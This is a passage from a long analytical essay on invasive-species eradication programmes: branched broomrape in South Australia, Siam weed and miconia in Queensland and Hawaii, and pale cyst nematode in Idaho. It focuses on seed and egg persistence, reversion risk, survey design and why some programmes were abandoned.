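No paddock had yet been clear for 12 years, so he fitted a logistic curve to the counts and extended it. The curve puts the chance of finding broomrape in the twelfth year at 0.85% on the 2005 data, 1.94% on 2006, 0.68% on 2007, 0.17% on 2008 and 0.12% on 2009. (These are the percentages in Correll's own table. The coefficients printed beside it are one year out of step, and they fit the 2009 counts less well.)

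The 2009 figure is encouraging, but there were only two reversions among 180 paddocks beyond seven years, and the rest of the curve follows from its assumed shape. Prider, Correll and Warren (2012), in *A model for risk-based assessment of Phelipanche mutelii (branched broomrape) eradication in fields*, later put the risk at 1% after 12 years, about eight times the 12-year figure from the 2009 data, and 0.1% after 20.

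The percentages are also for a single year, and a paddock that passes its twelfth year can still revert later. Summing the same curve over all later years gives a further risk of about 0.2% on the 2009 data and about 6% on the 2006 data.

### A small risk across many paddocks

Eradication fails if broomrape comes back in even one released paddock and nobody deals with it. If each paddock has a chance p of reverting and the paddocks are independent, the chance that at least one of n paddocks reverts is

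1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.12%, a single paddock is very unlikely to revert. For 100 paddocks, the chance that all of them stay clear is 0.9988^100, or about 89%, so the chance of at least one reversion is about 11%. Correll puts this risk at roughly 1% for the 14 paddocks due for release in 2012, and says it would approach 10% in later years as many more came due.

For all 824 paddocks known in 2010, the chance of at least one reversion is 63%. With Prider and colleagues' figure of 1% per paddock, the chance is 63% for just 100 paddocks, and the programme should expect about eight reversions among all 824.

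The paddocks share the same weather, so they are not independent. A good season for broomrape would bring several reversions at once, and a poor one might bring none. The expected number of reversions stays the same, but the programme could have a few quiet years and then a bad one.

### Why the end was decades away

The infested area was 7,450 hectares in 2008, according to Panetta and colleagues. Crews found plants on 1,634 of those hectares that year. Only 29 hectares had been clear for nine years, and none had been clear for longer.

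The 2009 reversion rates give a rough estimate of how long the rest would take. At those rates, more than a third of paddocks would revert at least once before completing 12 years. If those paddocks had to start again, more than a third of them would revert a second time, and so on. Starting from 852 paddocks, fewer than one would be left after about seven rounds. Most reversions come within three years of the last find, so the last paddock would finish about 30 years after the start. This assumes that crews find no new infested paddocks, but in 2011 they found 28.

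Published estimates were longer. Panetta and colleagues simulated the programme and predicted that it would need another 73 years from 2008, at an additional cost of A$67.9 million in present value. The same model gave 159 years under 2003 conditions and 94 years under 2006 conditions, so prospects had been improving. Prider and colleagues predicted 38 to 62 years. The programme's own researchers were the most optimistic, expecting a seed life of 15 to 20 years to extend the work to 2035.

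### Ten tonnes of soil

Testing the soil for seed might seem quicker than surveys that take 12 years to give an answer. In 2003, Correll and Nick Secomb, a project officer on the programme, worked out what soil testing would involve.

If one broomrape plant per hectare sheds 10,000 seeds and they scatter evenly, there is one seed per square metre. A square metre of soil 7 cm deep weighs about 100 kg, so collecting the 100 seeds needed for a viability test would take ten tonnes of soil. Correll and Secomb say that if only a tenth of the seeds remain, ten tonnes might be needed to find a single seed.

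That last figure looks too high. Their own assumptions give about one seed per tonne, so ten tonnes would be right only if the people sorting the soil missed nine seeds out of ten. The method fails even at one tonne per seed. Staff would need to process about three tonnes, without missing any seeds, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the average infested paddock, which covered about 71 hectares, contained the remaining seed of only one plant rather than one plant per hectare, they would need to process around 200 tonnes, and finding nothing would still not prove that the paddock had no seed.

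Real seed is densest near the plant that shed it. Correll and Secomb calculated that if 1,000 seeds survive and half of them are within a metre of where the plant stood, a soil core 10 cm wide taken at that spot would contain about 54 seeds, and one taken a metre away would contain two. Coring can therefore test a patch where someone has mapped a plant, but it is of little use for finding seed from a plant that nobody saw, which is the seed most likely to undo an eradication.

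Researchers later developed a DNA test that estimates the number of broomrape seeds in a small soil sample. In 2011 they used it on a pasture at Bowhill where broomrape had last been recorded in 2006. They saw no broomrape in the plot, but the test indicated nearly 1,300 seeds per square metre in the top 15 cm of soil. DNA alone does not show how many of those seeds were alive. Even so, a paddock could evidently still hold a lot of seed several years into its monitoring period.

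### Seed that would not die

The 12-year rule depended on the seed bank being nearly empty after 12 years. Early results from a burial trial suggested that it would be. Researchers had buried seed in steel mesh at two sites around the start of 2003. After almost six years, they projected that the number of viable seeds would fall to a thousandth of the original between year 7 and year 13.

The projection was flawed. According to a note in the seed bank volume of PIRSA's *Compendium of branched broomrape research*, the laboratory had apparently counted only the seeds that germinated in the early years, and so had counted dormant seeds as dead. When staff dug up more seed in 2010 and tested it properly, they found that 78% to 86% was still viable at one site after eight years, and 6% to 15% at the other.

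Nobody could explain the difference. The two plots differed in seed batch, packets and weed control, so they were not a fair comparison. Researchers tested the soils and found that seed had lasted longest in the soil that absorbed water most easily, which contradicted the idea that water-repellent soil had kept the long-lived seed dry. A third trial, which began in 2008, fell between the two, with viability down by about half after five years.

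Even at the faster site, seed lost only about 20% to 29% of its viability each year, which is slow for an eradication programme. At those rates, 10 million seeds would take about 50 to 70 years to fall to one viable seed. The laboratory ageing test did not predict this persistence. Its result was 39 days, which normally means that seed lasts one to three years in the field.

Warren's history says that the seed survives in Mallee soils "for decades", but this goes beyond the data, since the longest trial had run for eight years. Seed bottled in the laboratory stayed almost fully viable for seven or eight years and then died quickly, with less than 10% alive after 11 years. Buried seed might also decline suddenly after years of little change, but in 2011 nobody knew whether it would, and a government deciding whether to keep paying could not assume so.

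The burial results also make Correll's figures less reassuring. A paddock could have a low chance of reverting because its seed was dead, or because the farmer had kept hosts off it. In the second case, the risk would rise again once quarantine ended and the farmer let hosts grow. The 2011 survey gave some reason to worry about this. Broomrape came up in 11.5% of the known infested paddocks that year, against a target of less than 8%. Correll's counts for 2009 come to about 5%. If the 2009 and 2011 figures are comparable, the reversion rate more than doubled in two years.

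### Why governments stopped

Independent reviews in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008 concluded that eradication was feasible. A fifth review, in 2011, found that it was not technically feasible "within the constraints of current or potential future investment", according to the National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape's *Transition to Management Plan for Branched Broomrape* (2012). Its three reviewers included Dane Panetta, whose model had just predicted that eradication would take another 73 years. They also found no public benefit large enough to justify continued government funding unless industry shared the cost. Industry had no obligation to contribute, because Australia's cost-sharing agreement for plant pests excluded weeds. The National Management Group for Weeds, which oversaw the programme, accepted the review in August 2011.

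By then the weed looked less dangerous. Officials had justified the programme on the grounds that the weed was *Orobanche ramosa*, a serious crop pest overseas. Weeds Australia still cites yield losses of up to 90% for branched broomrape. In March 2011 a genetic analysis in Europe identified the South Australian plants as *Phelipanche mutelii*, a relative that mostly lives on wild daisies and does less damage to crops. This matched the experience of crews, who occasionally found the parasite on canola but never recorded a significant loss of yield in the entire programme.

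The feared trade bans had not happened either. No country had objected to Australian grain or hay because of broomrape, and only some South American buyers of seed for sowing had asked for certificates.

The lack of crop damage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programme was suppressing the weed the whole time. Farmers had to control it by law, and grants of about A$1 million a year helped them do so. IPPC's *Update on branched broomrape in South Australia* (2010), a notice from Australia to its trading partners that officials last revised in 2015, reports no yield problems where farmers use herbicide in the crop, which is a narrower claim. But most grain farmers would use herbicide anyway, so the weed is probably a minor problem for them.

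An economic comparison also counted against eradication. Consultants estimated that, over the 30 years to 2029, eradication would bring a net benefit of A$342 million and containment A$344 million. Both figures assumed that broomrape would otherwise spread to all suitable land within 60 years and reduce crop yields by up to 35%, but no loss close to that size had been seen in the field. The period was also too short to capture the main advantage of eradication, which is that spending eventually stops. On Panetta and colleagues' forecast, the programme would still have had about 50 years to run in 2029.

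### Dormancy, extent or weak benefits

The size of the infestation was the early obstacle to eradication. Fumigating the 160 hectares known in 1998–99 would have cost about A$2.8 million at the price crews later paid, which a government might well have accepted, but the actual infestation was already many times larger. By the time anyone knew roughly where the weed was, destroying its seed directly was unaffordable.

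After that, seed dormancy determined how long the programme had to run. If the seed had died within three years, most paddocks would have cleared in the early 2000s, and the programme might have coped with the new finds. Because the seed lasted well beyond eight years, every new or reverted paddock needed more than a decade of surveys.

Governments probably stopped paying for the programme in 2011 because the benefits of eradication were too small. Seed dormancy and the size of the infestation made eradication slow and expensive, but they do not explain the decision. The witchweed programme in the Carolinas faced long-lived seed over a larger area and has continued for about seventy years, because officials believed that the corn belt was at risk. In 1999 South Australian officials valued the crops at risk from broomrape at A$2.3 billion. If the weed had been ruining those crops, another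 A$68 million would have looked cheap. Even with such small benefits, governments might have kept paying if the programme had been ten years from finishing instead of seventy.

### Management since 2012

A two-year transition with a budget of A$1.67 million began in July 2012. Plant Health Australia's *Branched broomrape* reports that on 1 July the state lifted the quarantine on every property that had never had the weed or had been clear of it for 12 years. This reduced the quarantine area from about 210,000 hectares to 107,000. The annual search of the whole district ended, but the remaining properties still faced restrictions on high-risk goods, such as hay containing host plants, and on machinery that might carry soil.

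By June 2014 the state had released all the other properties, including those where broomrape was still coming up. Responsibility passed to farmers, who received a manual on controlling the weed. Officials also changed the national grain standards to allow the same level of broomrape seed as other weed seed.

Branched broomrape remains a declared plant in South Australia, so landholders have a legal duty to control it and prevent its spread. Warren's history, updated in 2022, reports no trade problems since the quarantine ended and no finds in other regions of the state. The trade record is good evidence, because a buyer who objected would have said so. The lack of finds is weaker evidence, because the plant shows above ground for only part of the year and the programme had needed 17 teams every spring to find it. The transition plan warned that without general surveys, the known distribution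 would no longer match the real one.

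## Miconia and Siam weed in Queensland and Hawaii

South Australian officials had been fighting broomrape for 18 years before a burial trial showed how long its seed could live. Programmes against two woody weeds from tropical America, Siam weed (*Chromolaena odorata*) and miconia (*Miconia calvescens*), also learned how long the seed lives only after work had begun. Siam weed is a shrub that can grow 5 metres in a year. Miconia is a small rainforest tree that people planted for its huge leaves. Dense stands cover about two-thirds of Tahiti, according to the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, an Australian research body.

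### Siam weed at Bingil Bay

Australia's first known Siam weed turned up in July 1994 near Bingil Bay, on the wet coast of north Queensland. It seemed to occupy only two small catchments, and governments began a five-year eradication programme within weeks.

In glasshouse germination tests, soil from the site gave 9,050 seeds per square metre at first, 12.5 after seven years, and none 12 years after discovery. Crews believed they had prevented all seeding in the first seven years. In a nearby trial that began in 2000, researchers left packets of 50 local seeds on the surface or buried them 2 or 10 cm deep. After five years 1.5% of the seeds were alive, and after seven years none were.

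Brooks and Setter conclude from this and other evidence that most living Siam weed seed is gone within four to eight years, but a programme can't stop then. The fall from 9,050 to 12.5 in seven years is a loss of about 61% a year. The table applies that rate to one hectare at the starting density.

| Years without new seed | Share of seed left | Seeds left in the hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.5 million |
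| 4 | 2.3% | 2.1 million |
| 5 | 0.9% | 820,000 |
| 7 | 0.14% | 125,000 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 49,000 |
| 12 | 0.001% | 1,100 |
| 19 to 20 | almost none | 1 |

Both estimates can therefore be right, because over 97% of the seed is gone after four years, but the expected number per hectare takes 19 to 20 years to fall to one. The empty packets in year seven are also consistent with 125,000 living seeds per hectare, because at that survival rate a few hundred buried seeds would probably include no survivors. By year 12 there would be about one seed in every nine square metres, so soil samples could easily miss them all.

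The hectare is only an illustration, because the first samples probably came from a dense patch and few infestations would have that much seed across a whole hectare. The loss rate is based on two counts, and the second may come from only a few seedlings. But the packets support this rate, since 1.5% survival after five years implies a loss of about 57% a year.

Assuming a constant rate of loss may also be too optimistic. In a glasshouse test cited by Brooks and Setter, up to 9% of South African seed was still alive and ungerminated after 12 months. If the Bingil Bay seed bank also fell to 9% in its first year, it must have lost only about 50% a year after that to reach 12.5 in year seven. The wait for the hectare would then be nearly 24 years.

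### How the Siam weed programme ended

The programme ran well past its planned five years because crews kept finding the weed in new places, including drier country inland and west of Townsville. By 2012 it had cost about A$7.0 million over 17 years, according to *Natural Asset Management* (2012), published by FNQROC, a regional organisation of councils. Annual funding ranged from A$167,000 to A$1.267 million. The federal government paid half and Queensland 28%. New South Wales, Western Australia and the Northern Territory paid the rest, hoping to keep the weed out.

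Governments gave up on eradicating Siam weed in Queensland in 2012. Australia's official notice to its trading partners, IPPC's *Siam weed in Queensland, Australia transitions to management* (2013), attributes the decision to the difficulty of determining how far the weed had spread across whole catchments. The known infestations covered only 159 hectares, about a fiftieth of the land that broomrape infested in South Australia, but they were scattered over more than 400 km of coast and hinterland.

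Modelling published by RIRDC, a government body for rural research, had found no scenario that achieved eradication within 20 years. Eradication would have cost A$10.1 million in present value over 50 years, about a seventh of the A$68 million forecast for finishing the broomrape programme. Cost alone therefore probably did not decide the matter.

Siam weed seed dies at least twice as fast as broomrape seed did in the South Australian trials. If crews had found every infestation in 1994, they might have finished in about 20 years. Instead, they kept finding new infestations, each with its own seed bank and needing years of work, and nobody knew how many more there were.

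Green (2017) reports in *Siam weed (Chromolaena odorata) the recent past and options for the future!* that Siam weed was spreading around the known areas and had appeared in several catchments previously thought free of it. Landholders now do most of the control work. In 2024 the Queensland Parks and Wildlife Service said its rangers were working with Aboriginal rangers to contain the weed in Bowling Green Bay National Park.

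### How long miconia seed lasts

Estimates of how long miconia seeds survive have risen as eradication programmes have continued. The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions puts it at more than six to eight years, and perhaps more than ten. On Raiatea, an island in French Polynesia, seedlings came up 16 years after crews removed the local seeding trees. On O'ahu, in Hawaii, the figure is 20 years.

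The O'ahu figure comes from the Wahiawā botanical garden, where miconia first reached the island in 1961. The garden removed its mature tree in 1996 and was still finding seedlings in 2016. Crews had searched the whole area at least three times without finding any miconia, so the seedlings very probably grew from the old tree's seed.

All of these figures are minimums. A field record can show seed surviving only for as long as a site has had no seeding trees, and nobody has kept a miconia site clear for much longer than 20 years. A new programme that treats the highest published figure as the seed's maximum lifespan may therefore stop too soon.

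Germinable seed on Raiatea fell from 4,500 per square metre in 1993 to under 1,000 in 1995, a loss of at least 53% a year. If that rate had continued, there would have been about one seed in every 18 square metres by 2008. Seed still germinated from soil samples taken that year, so the decline had probably slowed, and extrapolating from the early rate would have been misleading.

In a similar case in Queensland, crews removed mature miconia from a small infestation near Julatten in 2001, and seedlings were still coming up in 2011. Fresh seed is an unlikely explanation, because crews search hundreds of hectares around the site every year for another weed and have found no mature miconia.

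### Noisy soil counts

To measure the seed bank's decline directly, researchers took soil cores every year from 2004 to 2008 at El Arish, a large miconia infestation in Queensland. They sieved out the seed and found no decline. In 2011 a cyclone left tree trunks suspended over the plots, which made further sampling difficult. The original plan allowed for ten rounds of sampling, and Brooks and Setter concede in *Issues and solutions for researching weed eradication target species* that ten were too few for this species.

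More data does not always make a forecast more reliable. Limnocharis seed counts from a Queensland stream went from 623 in 2003 to 1,252 in 2006, 323 in 2009 and 8 in 2010, and they can support very different forecasts depending on where the series ends. The counts up to 2009 imply a loss of about 10% a year, at which rate 10 million seeds would take almost 150 years to fall to one. Including the 2010 count raises the estimated loss to 46% a year and shortens the time to 26 years.

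That last count is weak evidence of a collapse. All eight seeds came from one of the 40 samples, so sampling a slightly different spot could have given a count of zero. Crews also removed 23 plants from the site in 2010, one more than the year before. Seedlings were still emerging in 2014, 11 years after the last recorded seeding. In *Progress towards the eradication of Limnocharis flava from Australia*, Brooks, Erbacher and Maher describe the seed bank as much more persistent than the evidence available in 2008 suggested.

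A burial trial avoids much of this noise. One for miconia began at South Johnstone in October 2010. Researchers planned to retrieve seed packets every six months for two years, then yearly until October 2026 (year 16), and to continue after that if any seed was still alive. The trial had reached its sixth retrieval by October 2014, but the programme's main progress papers since then include no seed counts from it. Each retrieval covers only about 625 miconia seeds, so even if all of them were dead, up to about 0.5% of the seed in the ground could still be alive.

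### The O'ahu programme

On O'ahu, miconia grew in three botanical gardens, at two private homes and in a commercial park. All the owners agreed to destroy their trees, but birds had already spread the seed. The O'ahu Invasive Species Committee, a University of Hawaii project, hired its first staff in late 2001 and began surveys in 2002.

Every three years, its crews search on foot within 800 metres of every mature tree and 500 metres of every immature one. Every two years, helicopter crews search ground too steep to walk, flying low enough for the rotor wash to turn the leaves and expose their purple undersides. The helicopter crews also check a further 800 metres around each mature tree for outliers.

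| Year | Mature trees | Immature trees over 2 m | Area searched (square km) | Mature trees per square km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 40 | 94 | 8.26 | 4.8 |
| 2003 | 4 | 21 | 9.37 | 0.4 |
| 2008 | 0 | 37 | 20.53 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1 | 48 | 23.25 | 0.04 |
| 2012 | 5 | 83 | 14.87 | 0.3 |
| 2015 | 12 | 123 | 39.44 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 12 | 94 | 54.71 | 0.2 |

The density of mature trees fell by about 95% between 2002 and 2016, which the managers reasonably count as success in preventing a full-scale invasion. But most of the fall came in the first year, when crews removed trees that had been growing before the programme began. Part of the fall also came from a change in the surveys, which at first concentrated on places with known trees and later included a lot of forest with none.

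There has been little progress since about 2006. Crews found 12 mature trees in both 2015 and 2016, more than in any year since 2002, although they also searched more land. The taller immature trees are also a concern, because any that crews miss will probably be mature by the next survey.

Some trees matured because crews could not reach them in time. The search area had grown to 91 square km, including about 4,000 private lots, and the programme needs permission to enter each lot. About 95% of owners agree, but one owner of an entire valley took several years to agree, and trees there had matured by the time a crew entered.

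Money was also short in some years, and the managers say funding cuts left some required surveys undone. Covering 91 square km every three years means searching at least 30 square km a year. The crews searched less than that in every year before 2015, though the area they had to cover was presumably smaller then.

Trees that seeded during these gaps may have spread the weed into new watersheds. In 2009 no known immature tree was more than about 1,600 metres from a mature one. In 2015 a crew looking for other species found one 6,900 metres away, and in 2017 another such crew found a patch of mature and immature trees 2,400 metres from the nearest known mature tree. About 99% of immature trees grow within 350 metres of a known mature tree, but that figure comes largely from searches near known trees, so it probably understates how far the seed travels.

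The managers' main advice to other programmes is to spend heavily at the start. Their own programme took eight years to establish where the weed was, and its budget grew only gradually. They ran just one programme, so they can't compare it with a well-funded one, but the way seed banks build up supports their advice. Removing trees before they fruit keeps new seeds out of the soil, and money spent later can't undo the seeding. A healthy 10-metre tree can produce about 3 million seeds at a time, two or three times a year, and each site where one fruits then needs at least another 20 years of searches.

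### Time to first fruit and how often crews search

To keep new seed out of the soil, crews have to visit each place at least once after a plant is big enough to see and before it fruits. The time to first fruit therefore sets the longest safe gap between surveys, however long the seed lives. When the Queensland programmes began, nobody knew how long most of their target weeds took to fruit under local conditions. Researchers found out by tagging a few seedlings in the field instead of pulling them, and by growing others in pots.

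| Weed | Shortest time from germination | Typical survey schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Limnocharis | 46 days to immature fruit | Every four weeks |
| Siam weed | About four months to first flower | Mainly February to June |
| Clidemia | 365 days to ripe fruit | Yearly, with the densest parts every three months |
| Miconia | About four years to maturity | Every two years in Queensland, every three on O'ahu |

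Siam weed starts flowering in late April or early May, and seedlings less than four months old by then generally don't flower until the following year. Crews can therefore follow an unusual schedule, concentrating on the months around flowering.

Since crews miss plants, one visit before fruiting is rarely enough. Suppose a crew finds 80% of the plants present on each visit. With one visit, 20% of the plants go on to seed. With two, 4% do, if the crew still has an 80% chance of finding each plant it missed the first time. But crews may miss a seedling under dense ferns both times, so the true share will be higher than 4%.

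Growth measurements allowed Queensland's miconia programme to move from yearly surveys to one about every two years, which gives crews two chances to find even a fast-growing tree before it matures. Most trees take six to eight years to mature, according to Brooks and Erbacher in *Progress in the eradication of Miconia calvescens from Australia*, so crews get at least three chances to find them. On O'ahu, where ground surveys are three years apart, crews may get only one chance to find a tree that matures in four years.

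Crews found clidemia, a berry-bearing shrub related to miconia, near Julatten in 2001 and relied on a large yearly survey for much of the outlying area. A year between surveys was too long because, as Brooks, Panetta and Sydes (2009) point out in *Progress towards the eradication of three melastome shrub species*, a plant missed in one survey can fruit before the next. In 2007 crews found nine reproductive clidemia plants on ground they had already searched, along a creek bank where the searchers' parallel tracks had drifted too far apart.

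Frequent surveys are feasible only where the infested area is small. In the year to June 2024, miconia took up 72% of the Queensland programme's 5,311 days of field work, or about 3,840 days, even though crews surveyed it only about every two years. Limnocharis took only 2%, although crews visit it monthly, because each infestation covers a few hectares at most. If miconia fruited as fast as limnocharis, searching its range every month would take about 24 times as much work, or 92,000 days a year. Its slow growth is one of the few things that make eradicating it practical.

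### The Queensland programme now

Queensland's programme against these weeds has run since late 2003 and has national funding until 2028. It still targets miconia, two related shrubs, limnocharis and mikania vine. *Progress of the National Tropical Weeds Eradication Program* (Brooks and Erbacher, 2025) describes its status as of June 2024.

Clidemia is no longer on the list. In 2009 Brooks, Panetta and Sydes warned that national eradication would be unlikely if more infestations turned up. The Invasive Species Council, a conservation group, describes an eradication that officials halted after a well-established infestation turned up in a national park near Innisfail, 150 km south of the first. The details of that account match clidemia. As with Siam weed, the programme failed because the weed was growing where nobody had looked.

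The miconia programme has made more progress. It divides its infestations into more than 1,200 one-hectare squares, and the share classed as active fell from 36% in June 2021 to 32% in June 2024. Progress is slow because seedlings keep appearing in new squares next to old ones and in squares that had been in monitoring. In 2023–24 crews found mature trees in only 0.1% of known squares, so most of the seedlings must come from seed shed before the programme found the infestation.

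By June 2021, more than 91% of miconia reversions had happened within the first five years of monitoring. The programme therefore calls a square "provisionally eradicated" once it reaches its sixth year, and 243 of the 1,141 squares known at the time had done so. The 91% figure is weak evidence for setting a monitoring period, because few squares had been monitored long enough to revert later. With surveys two years apart, a square can also reach its sixth year after only about three visits, and miconia seedlings can stay almost unchanged in deep shade for years. Brooks and Erbacher accept that late reversions may become more common as more squares are monitored for longer.

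Limnocharis in creeks and drains has needed more than ten years of control and 20 of monitoring. It also keeps turning up in garden ponds, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the older infestations, because people grow it as a vegetable and sell it online. Even if the programme exhausted every known seed bank, it could still have to deal with new plantings.

Mikania vine is the closest to eradication. Plants were present at only one of its infestations in June 2024, and 58% of its squares had been clear for at least six years. Its seed seems to be the shortest-lived of the group, and reversions after five clear years are less likely than for the other weeds. The programme is using the mikania records to work out what to require before declaring an infestation eradicated. The criteria under discussion include the years since the last plant and since the last mature plant, how close other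 mature plants are, and how often and thoroughly crews have searched.

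## Potato cyst nematode eggs in Idaho

Officials in Idaho are trying to eradicate the pale cyst nematode (*Globodera pallida*), a microscopic roundworm that feeds on potato roots. Queensland's weed programmes judge a site mainly by the plants that crews find there, but the Idaho officials dig up the nematode's dormant eggs and test whether they are alive. The officials started in 2006 and released their first infested field from quarantine in 2025. Most of the other infested fields have passed the laboratory tests, but of the 13 fields with results from growing potatoes again, seven had living eggs.

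### Eggs inside a dead female

When chemicals from the roots of a potato or a close relative reach an egg, a juvenile hatches, enters the root and injects substances that turn root cells into a feeding site. *Adaptation of the Cyst Nematode Globodera pallida* (2025) describes how juveniles tend to become female if their feeding site is good and male if it is poor. After mating, the female dies and its body hardens into a cyst containing 300 to 500 eggs. According to APHIS's *Pale Cyst Nematode*, the eggs can survive in the soil for 30 years, and an unchecked infestation can reduce yields by 20% to 70%.

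If farmers stop growing potatoes, most of the eggs stay dormant. *Crop Rotation with Resistant Potato and Solanum sisymbriifolium to Control Globodera pallida* (Hickman and Dandurand, 2025) puts the yearly loss without a host at about 20% to 40%. Some eggs hatch without a signal, and weather and microbes kill others. By the formula used for seed banks, 10 million eggs would take 32 to 72 years to fall to one. APHIS's *Pale Cyst Nematode Program Associated Field Deregulation Protocol* gives at least 30 years for eradication without treatment, which fits the 40% rate. The unhatched juveniles live on stored fat and take at least 7.5 years to use half of it. As the fat runs down, they become less able to infect a root, so some very old eggs may be alive but harmless.

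One crop of susceptible potatoes (those on which the nematode can reproduce) can undo years of decline. In a British study of the golden nematode, a close relative, four to six years of barley reduced the population from 20 eggs per gram of soil to about one. The next susceptible potato crop multiplied it by up to 50. If the population fell by 20% to 40% a year without a host, reversing a 50-fold increase would take 8 to 18 years.

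### Making the eggs hatch

As with ethylene and false hosts for witchweed, the quickest way to empty the soil is to make the eggs hatch where the juveniles cannot reproduce. Litchi tomato (*Solanum sisymbriifolium*), a trap crop, does this. Resistant potatoes have a similar effect and also give the farmer a harvest. The figures in the table are from Hickman and Dandurand, except the one for quinoa, which is from PotatoPro's *No Silver Bullet for Potato Cyst Nematode* (2026). The last column assumes the same loss every year.

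| Crop grown for one season | Change in eggs | Years from 10 million eggs to one |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a non-host | Down 20–40% | 32–72 |
| Quinoa | Down by up to 40% | 32 or more |
| Litchi tomato | Down 70% | 13 |
| Resistant potato (Innovator) | Down 70% | 13 |
| Susceptible potato, destroyed after eight weeks | Down by up to 93% | 6 or more |
| Susceptible potato, grown to harvest | Up by as much as 50-fold (golden nematode) | Never |

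Quinoa may do no better than leaving the field empty, though a farmer could at least sell it.

The 70% figures come from an Idaho experiment in which Hickman and Dandurand buried buckets of soil containing 300 cysts each. They grew litchi tomato or Innovator in the first year, one of those or barley in the second, and susceptible Russet Burbank potatoes in the third. Litchi tomato and Innovator removed similar numbers of eggs in the first year, but only 58% of the eggs left by litchi tomato were alive, compared with 89% for Innovator. For every 100 eggs at the start, about 17 living eggs remained with litchi tomato and 27 with Innovator.

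After three years, every rotation had reduced the nematode population by 99% to 100%, even when it ended with a susceptible crop. Where litchi tomato had grown for two years, the researchers found no cysts. A 99% reduction is a very good result for a farmer, but each bucket started with roughly 100,000 eggs, so about 1,000 would remain.

Farmers have not widely adopted litchi tomato, because seed is hard to get. Idaho also has no resistant potato for commercial use. Most of its crop goes into French fries. Processors prefer white-fleshed russets for fries, and breeders are still working on a resistant one.

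### Quarantine and fumigation

The pest was first found in the United States in April 2006, when cysts turned up in soil at an Idaho potato grading station. Officials traced the cysts to at least seven fields in Bingham and Bonneville counties, according to *Potato Cyst Nematode; Quarantine and Regulations* (2007), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. APHIS (2019) counted 29 infested fields, and the total has since reached 32.

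All 32 fields lie within a radius of 8.5 miles. Crews have taken more than 540,000 soil samples elsewhere in Idaho. Laboratory staff have screened about 123,000 samples from other states and have not found the pest in any of them. Officials therefore probably know where nearly all of the infestation is. Staff on the broomrape programme never knew this about their infestation.

At the end of September 2025, the quarantine covered 3,420 acres in 31 infested fields and 2,846 acres of associated fields, which may have received soil from infested ones (APHIS, *Pale Cyst Nematode (PCN) Eradication Program*, 2025). The total of 6,266 acres is about a third less than the 9,300 acres the Associated Press reported in 2017. An associated field can leave quarantine after two clean surveys, one after each of its next two host crops.

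Farmers cannot grow potatoes or other hosts on an infested field until it passes the laboratory tests. Workers must wash soil off machinery before it leaves the field, and they steam-clean harvesters and other equipment with hard-to-reach places. The programme has treated almost 44,000 pieces of equipment since 2006.

The eradication program fumigates fields repeatedly to kill the eggs, now with 1,3-dichloropropene, sold as Telone II. Contractors treated about 538 acres in October 2024. One treatment may not be enough. The Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 Plant Industries Annual Report* (2025) describes a 143-acre field that still had living eggs after fumigation in 2025 and was due for another round in 2026.

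### The tests a field must pass

The original rule required staff to plant host crops in soil from the field and look for nematodes over three crop cycles, according to the Federal Register's *Amendments to the Pale Cyst Nematode Regulations* (2019). The current process has three stages.

Deregulating an infested field begins with a viability test. Under APHIS's *Pale Cyst Nematode Infested Field Deregulation Protocol* (2017), crews collect cysts from the known patches of infestation every year and after each fumigation. Laboratory staff then apply a fluorescent stain that only dead eggs absorb, which makes them glow green. If the sample contains no living eggs, a greenhouse test follows.

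University of Idaho researchers grow potatoes in greenhouse pots with cysts from the field and check whether the nematodes hatch, feed and reproduce. Each run takes 16 weeks, and they do three over 18 months, according to the trade magazine Spudman (2025).

An egg that looks alive may still be unable to produce a new generation. In a trial reported in *Effect of the trap crop, Solanum sisymbriifolium, on Globodera pallida, Globodera tabacum*, cysts that had spent ten weeks with litchi tomato had 23% fewer eggs than cysts in bare soil, a difference that could be chance. About the same share of eggs in each group looked alive under the microscope. But when the researchers grew potatoes afterward, the population from bare soil increased 2.8-fold, while the population exposed to litchi tomato fell by 99%.

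The owner of a field that passes the greenhouse test can grow potatoes there again, under lighter cleaning rules. Crews survey the whole field after each of the next three potato crops. If they find living nematodes, the ban on potatoes and the full cleaning rules return. After three clean crops, APHIS releases the field from regulation.

| Stage reached by 30 September 2025 | Fields | Acres |
|---|---|---|
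| Living eggs still present | 2 | 279 |
| Passed the viability test, greenhouse test in progress | 8 | 814 |
| Passed the greenhouse test | 21 | 2,327 |
| Released | 1 | 120 |

The Idaho State Department of Agriculture counted 25 fields that had passed the greenhouse test by the end of 2025, so four more had presumably passed in the last quarter. Only seven had passed by October 2014 (Spudman, *Idaho PCN eradication progresses*, 2014), and 12 by April 2018 (Spudman, 2018).

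The field results are less encouraging. One field had passed after one potato crop and four after two, but seven had failed, five on their first time through the process and two on their second. Counting the released field, seven of 13 had failed, though all 13 should have passed both laboratory tests before farmers planted them.

### Why a field can fail after passing

Laboratory tests can establish that the eggs in a sample are dead, but most of a field's eggs are never sampled. APHIS's standard survey takes about 20 pounds of soil per acre. If cysts lie in the top 25 cm, that is roughly one part in 126,000 of the soil that could hold them. If a field had 20,000 cysts with living eggs, spread at random, a survey at that rate would have about a 15% chance of picking up at least one. Sampling known patches improves the odds only if the surviving cysts are in those patches.

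Surviving nematodes multiply on a potato crop, which makes them easier to find. If the 20,000 cysts become 500,000, a 25-fold increase like those recorded for the golden nematode, the chance of finding one rises to about 98%. If they increase only 2.8-fold, as in the litchi tomato trial's bare soil, the chance is about 36%, which is a good reason to require more than one crop. Soil on machinery could also have brought cysts back to some of the seven fields, but surviving eggs seem a more likely explanation.

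Even with these limits, testing the eggs gives officials information that most weed programmes lack. Idaho's staff can examine dormant eggs directly, then supply the host that would make living ones hatch. The method also suits the nematode better than it suited broomrape, because a single cyst can contain more than 100 eggs, while staff might have had to collect ten tonnes of soil to find the 100 seeds needed for a broomrape viability test.

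Direct testing saves little time. The greenhouse stage takes 18 months. Idaho farmers typically grow potatoes one year in three, so a field planted with potatoes in year one will have its third crop in year seven. With the laboratory stages included, the process is not much shorter than South Australia's 12-year waiting rule for broomrape, but it gives better evidence because a host has grown in the field three times.

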